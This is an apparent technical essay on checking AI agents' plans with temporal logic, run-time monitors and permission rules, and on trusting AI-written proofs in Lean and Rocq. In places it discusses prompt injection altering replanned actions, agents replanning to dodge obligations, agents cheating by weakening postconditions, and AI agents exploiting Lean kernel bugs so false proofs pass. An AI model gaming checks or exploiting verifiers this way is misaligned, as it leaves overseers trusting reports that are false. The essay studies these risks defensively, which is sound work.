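Someone still has to confirm that the workflow is the right one. *Unleashing the Power of End-User Programmable AI* (Meijer, 2025) presents Universalis, a language that models write and domain experts can read to make that judgment. Its programs consist of English sentences with formulas in square brackets. In that style, the refund function might read: "The customer paid [@paid] and asks for [@request], so we refund [@r is min(@request, @paid)]." Preconditions such as [@paid >= 0] work like validation rules in Excel, and the system checks them just before the program runs.

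Meijer wants anyone who can write basic Excel formulas to be able to understand a Universalis program, but he reports no test of this with users. His two 2026 talks emphasise proof more. In one, he suggests using an SMT solver to check the agent's plan against formalised business rules. In the other, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (Meijer, 2026), the agent must supply a machine-checkable safety proof with each plan.

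### Rules about order

The mail rule is about where data goes. Many other rules are about the order of steps, and temporal logic can express these precisely. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- G p: p holds at every step.
- F p: p holds at some step, now or later.
- X p: p holds at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never hold, in which case p must hold forever.

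With ¬ for "not", the rule that an agent must not delete anything before the user confirms is

(¬delete) W confirm

Suppose a model writes a plan for removing old log files. We can draw the plan as an automaton, a diagram of states and the possible moves between them. This one has three states. In `list`, the agent shows the user the files and waits. In `confirm`, the user agrees. In `delete`, the agent deletes the files, and the plan ends. The agent can stay in `list`, move from `list` to `confirm`, and move from `confirm` to `delete`. The model has also added a direct move from `list` to `delete` for when there are fewer than ten files.

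A model checker explores the plan while keeping track of one extra fact, whether the user has confirmed:

1. It starts in `list`, unconfirmed.
2. Through `confirm`, it reaches `delete` with the user's agreement, which the rule allows.
3. Through the direct move, it reaches `delete` without agreement, which violates the rule.
4. It returns the violating path: `list`, `delete`.

The path identifies the move at fault. Once the model removes that move, no violating path remains, however long the user takes to answer.

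The choice between W and U matters if the user never answers:

| What happens | (¬delete) W confirm | (¬delete) U confirm |
|---|---|---|
| `list`, `confirm`, `delete` | Holds | Holds |
| `list`, `delete` | Fails | Fails |
| `list`, `list`, `list` and so on forever | Holds | Fails |

If an operator wrote U by mistake, the rule would reject the repaired plan, because the user might never reply. CaMeLoT's sample rule for disconnecting a suspicious computer from the network uses U. It requires every path through the plan to reach a confirmation if the computer's name comes from the model that reads untrusted text. As printed, the rule therefore seems to reject a plan that investigates a computer, finds nothing wrong and stops.

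The formula with W has a gap of its own, since it covers only the time before the first confirmation. If the plan returned to `list` for a second folder, the agent could delete that folder without asking. The operator can close this gap by requiring a new confirmation after every listing:

G(list → ((¬delete) W confirm))

The rule suggested for the Medicare portal, that the agent sends nothing more after a refusal until a person approves, has the same form.

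### From a robot's program to an automaton

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) applies model checking to robots. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes a plan as a short Python program that uses the robot's own functions. Another program converts the plan's loops and conditions into an automaton. The researchers combine the automaton with a model of the surroundings in which any fact can change at any step. For example, a pedestrian may appear or disappear.

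In one test, the robot had to turn right at an intersection under the rule

G(pedestrian → X ¬drive)

If the robot sees a pedestrian, it must not drive at the next step. The first plan, with the functions renamed, was:

```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
drive()
```

One plan lets the robot stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without looking again. The checker found this path, and a real robot running the plan drove on with a pedestrian present. A second plan, in which the robot looks again before every movement, passed the check. As Yang and colleagues print it, however, this plan loops forever. The rule does not require the robot to finish its turn, and a robot that never moved would also satisfy it.

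Another rule shows how easily a formula can go wrong:

G(¬(pedestrian or car or ¬stop sign) → X ¬stop)

When there is a stop sign but no pedestrian or car, the condition is true and the rule forbids the robot to stop. The researchers may have meant that a robot already waiting at the sign should drive on, or they may have included an extra "not" by mistake. The checker enforces the formula as printed in either case.

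This system shows the violating path to a person, who can add a worked example to the prompt. The researchers can also train the model on plans that passed. After training on 100 such plans, the model obeyed the driving rules nearly every time, an improvement of more than 50%. Putting a single example in the prompt worked about as well. On tasks for two other robots, the trained model's success rate rose by 30% on average, but the researchers tested only 20 plans per task.

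CaMeLoT instead returns the violating path to the model. A program translates the path into English, and the model repairs the plan until the plan passes or the attempts run out. CaMeLoT assumes that any loop may run any number of times, so it catches every violation a loop could cause but sometimes rejects a safe plan.

A long plan can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Yang and colleagues state in their abstract that a plan composed of safe parts is itself safe, but their theorem also requires a condition on the joins between parts. Without that condition, one part could end as a pedestrian comes into view and the next could begin with driving. Even with it, the theorem fails for rules that depend on how many times something happens. For example, two plans that each issue one refund in the middle both obey the rule "at most one refund", and nothing happens at the join, but together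 they issue two refunds. An operator with this kind of rule has to check the whole plan.

### Fourteen missions on a farm

A safety rule such as the one about pedestrians applies to every mission, so an engineer can write it once. Whether a robot does what a farmer asked for depends on the request, and farmers don't write temporal logic. Zuzuárregui and Carpin, in *As You Wish* (2026), a study from the University of California, Merced, therefore have a language model write the formula as well:

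1. One instance of Claude Sonnet 4 turns the farmer's request into a mission, while another turns the same request into a formula. They exchange only the number of tasks they found.
2. A program generates example sequences that the formula allows.
3. GPT-5, acting as arbiter, compares these examples with the request. If they don't fit, the second instance has to write a new formula.
4. The model checker SPIN checks the mission against the approved formula. If it fails, the first instance has to revise the mission.

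In one request, the robot was to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean one reading at each tree, two at each, or two between them. The arbiter rejected the first interpretation, and the model corrected the formula.

The researchers use a different company's model as arbiter to avoid a shared bias. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise it. But the same model still writes both the mission and the formula, so only the arbiter can catch a misreading that affects both.

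Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each and checked the resulting plans without sending a robot into a field. Grouped by type of request, the results were:

| Missions | Correct | Conflicts detected | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with precise wording | 24 of 25 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 with looser wording | 19 of 25 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 from farmers | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

A conflict means that the arbiter rejected the formula or SPIN rejected the mission. In ten cases the system detected a conflict and then produced a correct mission, which is evidence for the method. Six of the seven failures may be conflicts that the system never resolved. That would be a safer way to fail, because the robot stays where it is.

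The perfect score on the farmers' missions provides little evidence about verification, because the checks found nothing to correct. The researchers had collected about 50 requests and chosen some that suited their system. None of the farmers had used an "if" condition.

One of these farmers asked for a row of seeds 300 feet long. His field measures about 285 by 275 feet, and the models had been given its boundaries. This appears to be one of the missions that scored five out of five. The steps were in the right order, but the robot would have left the field. The researchers wanted formulas that a finite sequence of steps can satisfy, so they chose a type that leaves out the operator G. These formulas cannot express a rule like "always stay inside the field". The researchers conclude that such a system also needs constraints that apply to every mission.

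### When the agent departs from its plan

In Meijer's design, an ordinary program executes the plan exactly as written. Many agents instead let a language model choose each call as it goes along, and the model may not follow the plan. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a proof helps in that case.

Soteria's plans are automata with conditions on their transitions. Dafny checks that every tool call satisfies the tool's precondition, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path obeys the operator's policy. One airline rule allows the agent to cancel a reservation only after a check on that same reservation has shown that the passenger has not yet flown. This rule is more exact than (¬delete) W confirm, which does not specify what the user confirmed.

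During execution, the model sees the remaining steps of the plan as guidance. A monitor compares each call with the rules and blocks any call that would break one. The researchers added these parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks:

| | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
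| With proof | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With reusable sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without a violation. Plan verification prevented just three violations for each model, while the monitor prevented all of them. Most of the violations that remained after plan verification probably occurred because the models didn't follow the plan, although Dafny had also failed to fully verify some plans.

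The monitor blocks violations of a set of formulas, and the researchers counted violations of the same formulas, some of which they corrected or added while auditing the results. The zero violation counts therefore show that the monitor works, but not that the formulas match the airline's policy.

With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56% for the best rival method, and on 90% of 114 retail tasks, compared with 47%. But on 43 longer tasks involving files and documents, Opus succeeded on only 19% with Soteria and 12% without any safeguards. If violations are ignored, it completed 30% of these tasks without safeguards, so the claim that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" is too strong.

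Meijer wrote that nobody had formally measured how planning before acting affects an agent's usefulness. Soteria's figures give a first indication. With an unproved plan, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of the airline tasks, counting those completed with violations, and without a plan it completed 48%. Gemini completed 58% and 52%, respectively. Each difference is three tasks out of 50, which could be due to chance.

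### Contracts and permission rules

Other checks don't require a plan. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) puts a contract around each call to a language model. "DbC" stands for "design by contract", an established practice in which software components state their preconditions and postconditions. For example, if a model extracts the order number and the requested amount from a customer's email, the postcondition could be that the order exists and the amount is not negative. If the output fails, the layer sends the error message back to the model and tries again.

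Leoveanu-Condrei says such contracts are satisfied only probabilistically, because the retries may all fail. If they do, the layer runs the programmer's original function anyway, which can return the unchecked output or a safe default. This keeps a chatbot running, but an operator using it for refunds would have to make sure that the default pays nothing. The paper reports no experiments.

A permission rule decides whether a particular call may go ahead. Cedar, a language that AWS developed for such rules, bases the decision on who is asking, what they want to do, what they want to do it to, and any further facts that the calling program supplies. The mail rule might look like this:

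```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
unless { context.recipientIsInternal };
```

This rule is easy to read and enforce, but it forbids all outside mail, including a harmless reply to a supplier. To forbid only private mail, Cedar would need data from another program showing whether the text came from the mailbox. Cedar also keeps no history, so a rule about confirmation works only if another program records what the user confirmed, and the operator has to trust that program too.

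CaMeL's own permission rules depend on where each value came from, but they too apply only when the agent makes a call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team that requires approval before an agent isolates a computer. If the plan has no approval step, the agent can complete a long and expensive investigation before the rule stops it. Checking the plan would reveal the missing step before the investigation starts.

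### When the agent replans after every step

Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation with a customer. This is one reason an airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards. Each new plan needs a new proof, because the old proof covers only the old plan.

Rules about what must never happen can still hold even if the agent replans after every step, because each step it takes is then the first step of a plan that passed the check. But the checker needs a record of what has already happened. Without a record of the user's confirmation, it would reject a new plan that starts with the deletion. If the record contains only "confirmed", the agent could get permission to delete one folder, replan and delete another. The record therefore has to include the folder's name, and the rule has to require that it match the folder the agent is about to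 delete.

Rules about what must happen eventually are more fragile. Suppose a support agent has to close every ticket it opens. Each of its plans ends with closing the ticket and passes the check, but the agent always replans before reaching that step, so the ticket stays open. A run-time monitor cannot make the agent close the ticket either, but it can prevent the agent from declaring the task finished while the ticket is open. Soteria checks for outstanding obligations in this way.

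Replanning also weakens Meijer's protection against prompt injection. That protection depends on the model writing the plan before it reads any mail. If the model rewrites the plan afterwards, a malicious message can influence the new version. The rule about private data can still prevent the leak if the checker keeps track of which data is private, but the message may lead the agent to do something else that no rule forbids.

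Permission rules and contracts do not depend on a plan, so after replanning they still guarantee that each individual call meets its conditions.

An operator can also rule out replanning by giving the agent a fixed workflow, which developers often define as a graph of steps. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes AgentProof, a tool that extracts these graphs from four common frameworks and checks them before deployment. The result remains valid until somebody changes the graph, but the agent can't handle a situation for which the graph has no path.

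### When a tool does something else

A proof about a plan holds only if the tools work as described. Suppose `delete_file` has a bug and also deletes the folder when it removes the last file in it. A plan proven to change nothing except the file could then delete the folder too.

Soteria compares each tool's result with the tool's postcondition and aborts the task if they don't match. He and colleagues reason that once a contract turns out to be wrong, proofs that used it are unreliable. Aborting limits further damage but does not restore the folder. The check also covers only what the tool returns, so if `delete_file` reports success and doesn't mention the folder, the agent continues.

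A monitor has the same weakness. Suppose the tool that asks the user for confirmation wrongly returns "yes" whenever the user doesn't answer within a minute. The record then contains a confirmation followed by a deletion, so (¬delete) W confirm holds even though the user never agreed. The operator can find this fault only by testing the tool or verifying its code.

Whether permissions hold when a tool misbehaves depends on where the operator enforces them. A rule that only decides whether the agent may call `delete_file` doesn't limit what the tool does once it is called. If the tool runs under an account with access to only one folder, the operating system blocks access to everything else, regardless of the tool's description.

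## Whole programs built by agents: what stays outside the proof

While a proof about an agent's plan assumes that the tools work, a proof about a whole program assumes more, including that the compiler and the code that reads the program's files are correct. Agents now write programs large enough for these assumptions to matter. In one 2026 project, agents built a compiler that ran, but they never finished proving it correct. In another that year, agents built a compression library and finished the proof, but a 156-byte file could still corrupt the program's memory.

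### A compiler without its theorem

The research organisation Basis had four agents work for 14 days on a compiler from JavaScript, the language of web pages, to WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers run. The agents wrote 93,000 lines of Lean. They were supposed to prove the kind of guarantee that CompCert gives for C:

for every JavaScript program p, compile(p) does what p does

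A task list on the *VerifiedJS Agent Dashboard*, a page that tracks the agents' work, divides this into five steps with a theorem for each:

1. Elaboration replaces JavaScript's many constructs with a few from a small core language.
2. Closure conversion gives each function an explicit record of the outside variables it uses.
3. ANF conversion gives every intermediate result a name, which fixes the order of evaluation.
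4. Lowering turns the named steps into WebAssembly instructions.
5. Emission writes the instructions to a file.

Each of the five theorems has to show that its step leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A sixth theorem combines them, and its proof depends on all five.

All six theorems were still open on this list. Classes, some kinds of loop and other common constructs were only placeholder code, and the interpreter for the core language returned "unimplemented" for many constructs. The agents were supposed to fill these gaps and extend the test suite before working on the proofs, which had lower priority.

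That order gets a compiler running quickly, but it makes the proofs harder. A step can't preserve the meaning of a class if it replaces the class with a stub, and every new feature changes the code that the theorems are about. It would probably have been better to build and prove all five steps for a tiny part of JavaScript, say numbers and function calls, before adding other features.

Lean doesn't enforce such an order. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean still compiles the program, with a warning. The length of the code doesn't indicate how much has been proved either. The agents' 93,000 lines, which include the compiler itself, are more than twice the length of CompCert's proof.

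Other agent-written projects did finish their proofs. Rinard (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote all the code and proofs for Axon, a compiler in Lean with machine-checked proofs that the generated code is correct. He combined proofs about the compiler with translation validation, tests and audits. With this approach, if the team can't finish the proof of one step, they can check that step's output each time it runs instead. Rinard is describing his own compiler, though, and JavaScript is an unusually large and irregular source language.

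Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that manage digital money. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use the same data in conflicting ways. According to Lean, the work took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, though nobody repeated it by hand to test that estimate. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

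### A theorem without a safe program

The Lean version of zlib that de Moura described is called lean-zip. Ten agents built and proved it, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The main theorem covers all data d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level k:

decompress(compress(d, k)) = ok(d)

In April 2026 the post's author had a Claude agent attack the library over a weekend. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, because an agent that knew the code was verified might give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running a program on many automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times, while attached tools checked for illegal memory access. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in the original zlib.

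The attack uncovered two faults, neither of them in proved code.

One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which opens ZIP files. The agents that wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about this parser. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file itself. A tiny file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program makes this check.

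The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory and input for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. Sums on a 64-bit machine start again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so for the largest possible n:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the machine stores as 23

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and read the file past the end of that space. Attackers often use such faults to take control of a program. This one was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1 (2026-04-14)*, the same read now ends in an out-of-memory error.

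The same unchecked number in the ZIP file triggered both faults. One comparison in the parser would have protected lean-zip from both, but not the other Lean programs that used the runtime.

The theorem remained true despite the overflow because it is about two mathematical functions on sequences of bytes, and Lean's logic does not require memory to be reserved for a sequence. The overflow happened while the program was reading a file, before it began decompressing. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can send other data. The post calls decompression "exactly the inverse" of compression, which is a little too strong because the theorem shows only that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original.

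It is still remarkable that the Lean code ran a hundred million times without a memory fault. But the proofs may not be the main reason, since Lean guards array accesses and manages memory in every ordinary program, proved or not. The unproved parser had no memory fault of its own either. The fuzzers were set up to detect crashes, so they would probably have missed the decompressor returning the wrong bytes, which is the error the theorem rules out.

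CompCert is better evidence for the value of the proofs themselves. In 2011 the CSmith project, which the post cites, tested C compilers on random programs and looked for wrong results as well as crashes. It found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

The post's author describes the stripped library as "purely the verified code", although it included the unverified parser. An operator who hears "verified zlib" is even more likely to misjudge what the proof covers than someone who set out to attack the library.

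### The trusted base, layer by layer

For a program in Lean, the trusted base has roughly these layers:

| Layer | What a fault does | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The theorem is true, but it isn't what the operator wanted | Experts read it and try examples |
| Axioms | The proof assumes something it should have shown | A Lean command lists them |
| Kernel | Lean accepts an invalid proof | Other kernels recheck the proof |
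| Compiler | The machine code differs from the proved function | Tests |
| Runtime | Memory or input handling fails underneath correct code | Tests and fuzzing |
| Foreign code | A library in C returns a wrong result | Mostly its own developers' tests |
| Operating system | Files or permissions don't behave as expected | Rarely checked by the project, though seL4 has a proof |
| Hardware | A chip computes or stores a wrong value | The manufacturer's tests, or a second machine |

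The statement, the axioms and the kernel determine whether the theorem should be believed, and the remaining layers determine whether the running program follows it. The table omits lean-zip's archive parser because no theorem covered that part of the program.

For a compiler, the statement to be proved includes a definition of the entire source language, which is hard to get right. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the investment firm Paradigm, describes a compiler for Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum network. Solidity has no formal definition apart from its existing compiler, so Paradigm had to write one, and it expects that many differences between its definition and that compiler remain undetected. It awards points to anyone who demonstrates a difference. Once automated tests confirm the difference, an AI agent corrects the definition or passes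 the case to a person.

Axioms are much easier to check. The command `#print axioms` lists every assumption behind a theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three standard axioms are harmless, and `sorryAx` in the list means that part of the proof is missing. An operator who receives a compiler with a theorem called "EndToEnd" can therefore find out in seconds whether the theorem's proof is complete.

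The list of axioms has a further entry if the author used compiled code for a calculation and told Lean to accept the result. This is fast, but trusting the theorem then requires trusting the compiler. Independent kernels can't recheck such a proof because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a bogus Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026), and one entry of this kind in its list of axioms revealed the problem.

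Foreign code can enter a program where a reader of the proof wouldn't look for it. Lean's libraries replace some definitions with faster versions, so the proof is about the original definition but the program runs the replacement. For example, Lean uses GMP, a widely used arithmetic library, for large whole numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* warns that GMP versions before 6.3.0 can cause incorrect results in Lean in rare cases. Until Lean 4.33.1, Lean's own portable Linux builds contained GMP 6.1.2.

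The layers also depend on one another, because the kernel is itself a program that uses the runtime. The same release fixed an overflow bug in the 32-bit counter that records how many places refer to an object. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow the counter, cause the kernel to use memory it had already released, and exploit this to get a false theorem accepted. Kernels that don't use the Lean runtime were not affected.

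### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and Lean's kernel accepted it.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains how this happened. When a new data type refers to itself inside another type, the kernel rewrites the definition into a simpler helper type. If the other type had a parameter that none of its fields used, the rewriting dropped it and the kernel never checked it, so anybody could hide a malformed expression there. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement that is never true. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

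This bug violated the assumption that Lean's checker is correct. A proof of False is the worst outcome for a proof assistant because every other statement follows from it. With this bug, an agent could have "proved" that a function that always returns 0 pays each customer the refund they asked for.

Nobody would hit this bug through an honest slip. Lean's ordinary front end catches the malformed expression, so the proof has to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. But an agent can write code that does this, and training that rewards accepted proofs would reward the exploit too. Lean's manual therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator, which works like this:

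1. The operator writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, without a proof.
2. Comparator builds the agent's proof in a sandbox, so that the agent's code can't tamper with the check.
3. It exports the proof to a plain format.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the agent proved the operator's statement from permitted axioms, and runs the proof through one or more kernels.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that Comparator would have accepted the July exploit if it had used only the official kernel. The usual second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust, did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped. However, a week-old version of nanoda also accepted Kumar's disproof, because of an unrelated bug already fixed in the current version. The expression that the disproof put in the place Lean's kernel skipped was exactly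 the kind that the old nanoda mishandled. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps if people keep both kernels up to date, because the exploit needed two separate bugs. That seems right, but the kernels aren't fully independent. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a kernel written in Lean itself, with the aim of proving it correct. That kernel handles data types with code ported from the official kernel, so it inherited the July bug. In August another bug turned up in both nanoda and the official kernel, but Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean doesn't have it.

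The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists fixes for five definite soundness bugs, including the July one. Two of the five could have let an invalid proof past comparator when it used only the official kernel. AI models found several of that summer's bugs. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another that the company's internal models had found, and an OpenAI agent then built two exploits for it, both of which Nanoda rejected.

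This probably reflects better searching more than worse code. *Lean4Lean* pointed out in 2024 that soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the developers never thought an error was possible, so ordinary tests miss them. The release notes also concern false proofs that someone could construct on purpose, not theorems proved in good faith that turned out to be wrong.

A second check is fast enough to be routine. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that a kernel written from scratch rechecked Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, in about 37 minutes. But the operator has to request a second check. In comparator's sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the option for nanoda, one such checker, is off.

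### How well models prove real systems

On short functions, agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved every theorem they were given. Real systems are harder because each function depends on so much other code. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE*, took 849 proof tasks from eight Rust projects verified with Verus, including operating systems, storage systems and a memory allocator. The average task differs a good deal from one in VerusBench, an earlier collection of 150 small programs:

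| Average per task | VerusBench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in total | 32 | 947 |
| Lines of specification | 8 | 496 |
| Lines of proof | 10 | 50 |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.4 |

A lemma is a smaller theorem that a larger proof uses. The model has less trouble with loops here, but it has to interpret hundreds of lines of specification before it can start.

The best combination of model and agent proved over 80% of the tasks, in 7.2 minutes each on average. An earlier system with GPT-4o managed 20% or less on three comparable projects. With Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, a general coding agent with a short prompt did better than an elaborate system that prescribed each step. The prompt consisted mostly of warnings not to cheat, for instance by changing a postcondition. The agent could also run a program that checks for such changes.

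Training data can't easily explain the result, because the models succeeded on 83% of 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system that was not public until November 2025. They also proved 33 Atmosphere tasks that the human experts had not finished.

The benchmark leaves out a large part of the work. Experts had already written the specifications and divided each system into functions. The model is also given the statements of the lemmas used in the experts' proof, which are a strong hint. Basis's agents had to come up with all of this themselves. With 83% of the 157 Atmosphere tasks solved, about 27 remain open, and so does any theorem about the whole system that depends on one of them.

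Dalek-Bench requires Lean proofs within a whole repository, the verification project for the cryptographic library curve25519-dalek, which the messaging service Signal uses. Max Tan introduced it in May 2026 in his MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, and calls the preliminary results weak. He thinks agents need a better way to judge whether an unfinished proof is making progress, and clearer rules for choosing tools for each task. The contrast with VeruSAGE-Bench may be partly due to the language, since Verus leaves much of the routine reasoning to a solver.

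The models in the VeruSAGE study date from 2025, so its 80% figure probably understates what current models can do. The best agent in *Vero* did better than "weak" on larger Lean projects but left more than a third of them unfinished.

An operator offered a program that is 83% proved should ask which functions are unproved. In lean-zip, the unproved archive parser was a single module, but it opened untrusted files.

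## Existing software: proofs about machine code and proofs about a model of the code

The agents that built lean-zip wrote it in Lean, so their theorem could refer to the program directly. Most code, whether written by people or models, is in languages such as C, Java or Python and was not written with proofs in mind. An operator who wants to prove something about such code can either reason about the compiled machine code, which is what the computer runs, or translate the source code into a formal language and reason about the translation. Machine-code proofs are very large and have so far dealt with simple properties. A proof about a translation can be short and cover richer properties, but it applies to the original program only if the translation behaves the same way.

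### From fuzz tests to theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a program verification company. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

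A fuzz test is a short function that receives the fuzzer's altered bytes and passes them to the library, for instance as an image to decode. Developers had therefore already written down, in code, how to feed each library arbitrary input. The project built on this, as РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* describes:

1. Claude turned the fuzz test into a mathematical specification.
2. It examined the machine code of the library, compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design.
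3. It wrote a proof that this machine code meets the specification.
4. Rocq checked the proof.
5. Where Claude found a bug, it corrected the library and wrote a new proof for the corrected version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property and its main limit. For each entry point, the theorem is roughly:

for every input d under 64 MB, the program run on d exits normally

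A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion.

The theorem covers every file up to 64 MB, far more than fuzzing could test. The fuzzing attack on lean-zip ran the program about 106 million times. Even if every run had used a different four-byte file, the fuzzers would have covered only 2.5% of the roughly 4.3 billion possible files of that size.

The proofs for all 239 entry points total about 180 million lines. A typical one establishes much less than the entire proof of seL4 but is three times as long, at about 600,000 lines. A person could not review a proof that long, but doesn't have to, because Rocq checks every step.

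A proof about machine code doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The programs are also statically linked, so their libraries are copied into the same file and the proof covers them too. Such a proof would cover a fault like the one in the Lean runtime underneath lean-zip, provided that the fuzz test reached it.

### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

The project uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that years of fuzzing had missed. One was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers seldom try inputs that large because they rely on millions of quick runs. In another library, a counter could drop below its minimum during decompression and make the program write outside its own memory. A third program read out of bounds only when it handled its files in a particular order. The project also found a vulnerability in libexpat,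 a popular library for reading XML files.

РБК-Україна's list also includes a different kind of bug, a logic error that let users get around a restriction on loading files. A program can ignore such a restriction without crashing, so a no-crash proof would reveal the error only if the fuzz test contained an assertion about the restriction. Claude may have just noticed the bug while reading the code.

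A developer can confirm most of these findings without trusting the proofs, by running the library on the input that triggers the crash.

### What "exits normally" leaves out

A decoder that returned a black square for every photograph would satisfy the theorem, and so would a refund function that paid out whatever the customer asked for. The property is this weak because it has to fit 123 very different libraries without anyone explaining what each one is for. But the intent gap is small, because almost everyone wants a library not to crash.

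The 239 entry points average about two per library, and the proofs don't cover code that none of them calls. Lean-zip's proof missed its archive parser in much the same way. The programs also have to be single-threaded, so the proofs don't cover errors such as the double refund, in which two servers pay at the same moment.

The proofs also assume a model of Linux, and the real Linux may behave differently. They are about RISC-V machine code, which most operators probably never run, because most servers and phones have x86 or Arm processors and the compiler produces different machine code for those from the same source. The proofs are still good evidence that one of these libraries won't crash on an ordinary server, because most bugs are in the source and would have shown up in the RISC-V version too.

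Anthropic is assessing its own model, working with a company whose business is verification. Rocq checks proofs the same way no matter who wrote them, so an outside reviewer could concentrate on the 239 specifications and the models of RISC-V and Linux. Anthropic itself stresses that a verified library can still contain bugs.

### Sixteen fixes from a few prompts

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a model of the code instead. He asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, errors that depend on the timing of simultaneous steps.

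Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news. They attribute it to formalising, which forces a person or a model to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. For example, anyone who translates a function into Lean has to decide what it returns when the network fails, and may discover that the original does not define this case.

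A Lean translation of a program can be somewhat wrong and still help developers find bugs. If the Lean version seems to contain a bug, a developer can try to reproduce it in the real code, and if the translation was inaccurate, they lose only the time spent on a false alarm. But if Claude proves that the Lean version has no bugs of a certain kind, developers can't check that the same is true of the real code by running one input, so they have to know that the translation is right.

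Some replies to Cherny's post treated verification as a solved problem, while others dismissed it because nobody knew what the proofs were about. Tolmach and Klaus agree in part with the second group. They think the objection applies to proofs where nobody has checked the model or reviewed the specification. They have an interest in the answer because they work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their argument is easy to check on a small example.

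### A valid proof about the wrong program

Suppose the shop has an old Java function that decides whether to allow another refund on an order. It adds the new request to what the shop has already refunded and compares the sum with what the customer paid, all in cents:

```
static boolean allowed(int refunded, int request, int paid) {
  return refunded + request <= paid;
}
```

A model translates it into Dafny, line by line, and adds the obvious specification:

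```
method Allowed(refunded: int, request: int, paid: int)
    returns (ok: bool)
  requires refunded >= 0 && request >= 0 && paid >= 0
  ensures ok ==> refunded + request <= paid
{
  ok := refunded + request <= paid;
}
```

Dafny accepts this at once. The specification is what the head of payments wants, the proof is valid, and the two programs look identical.

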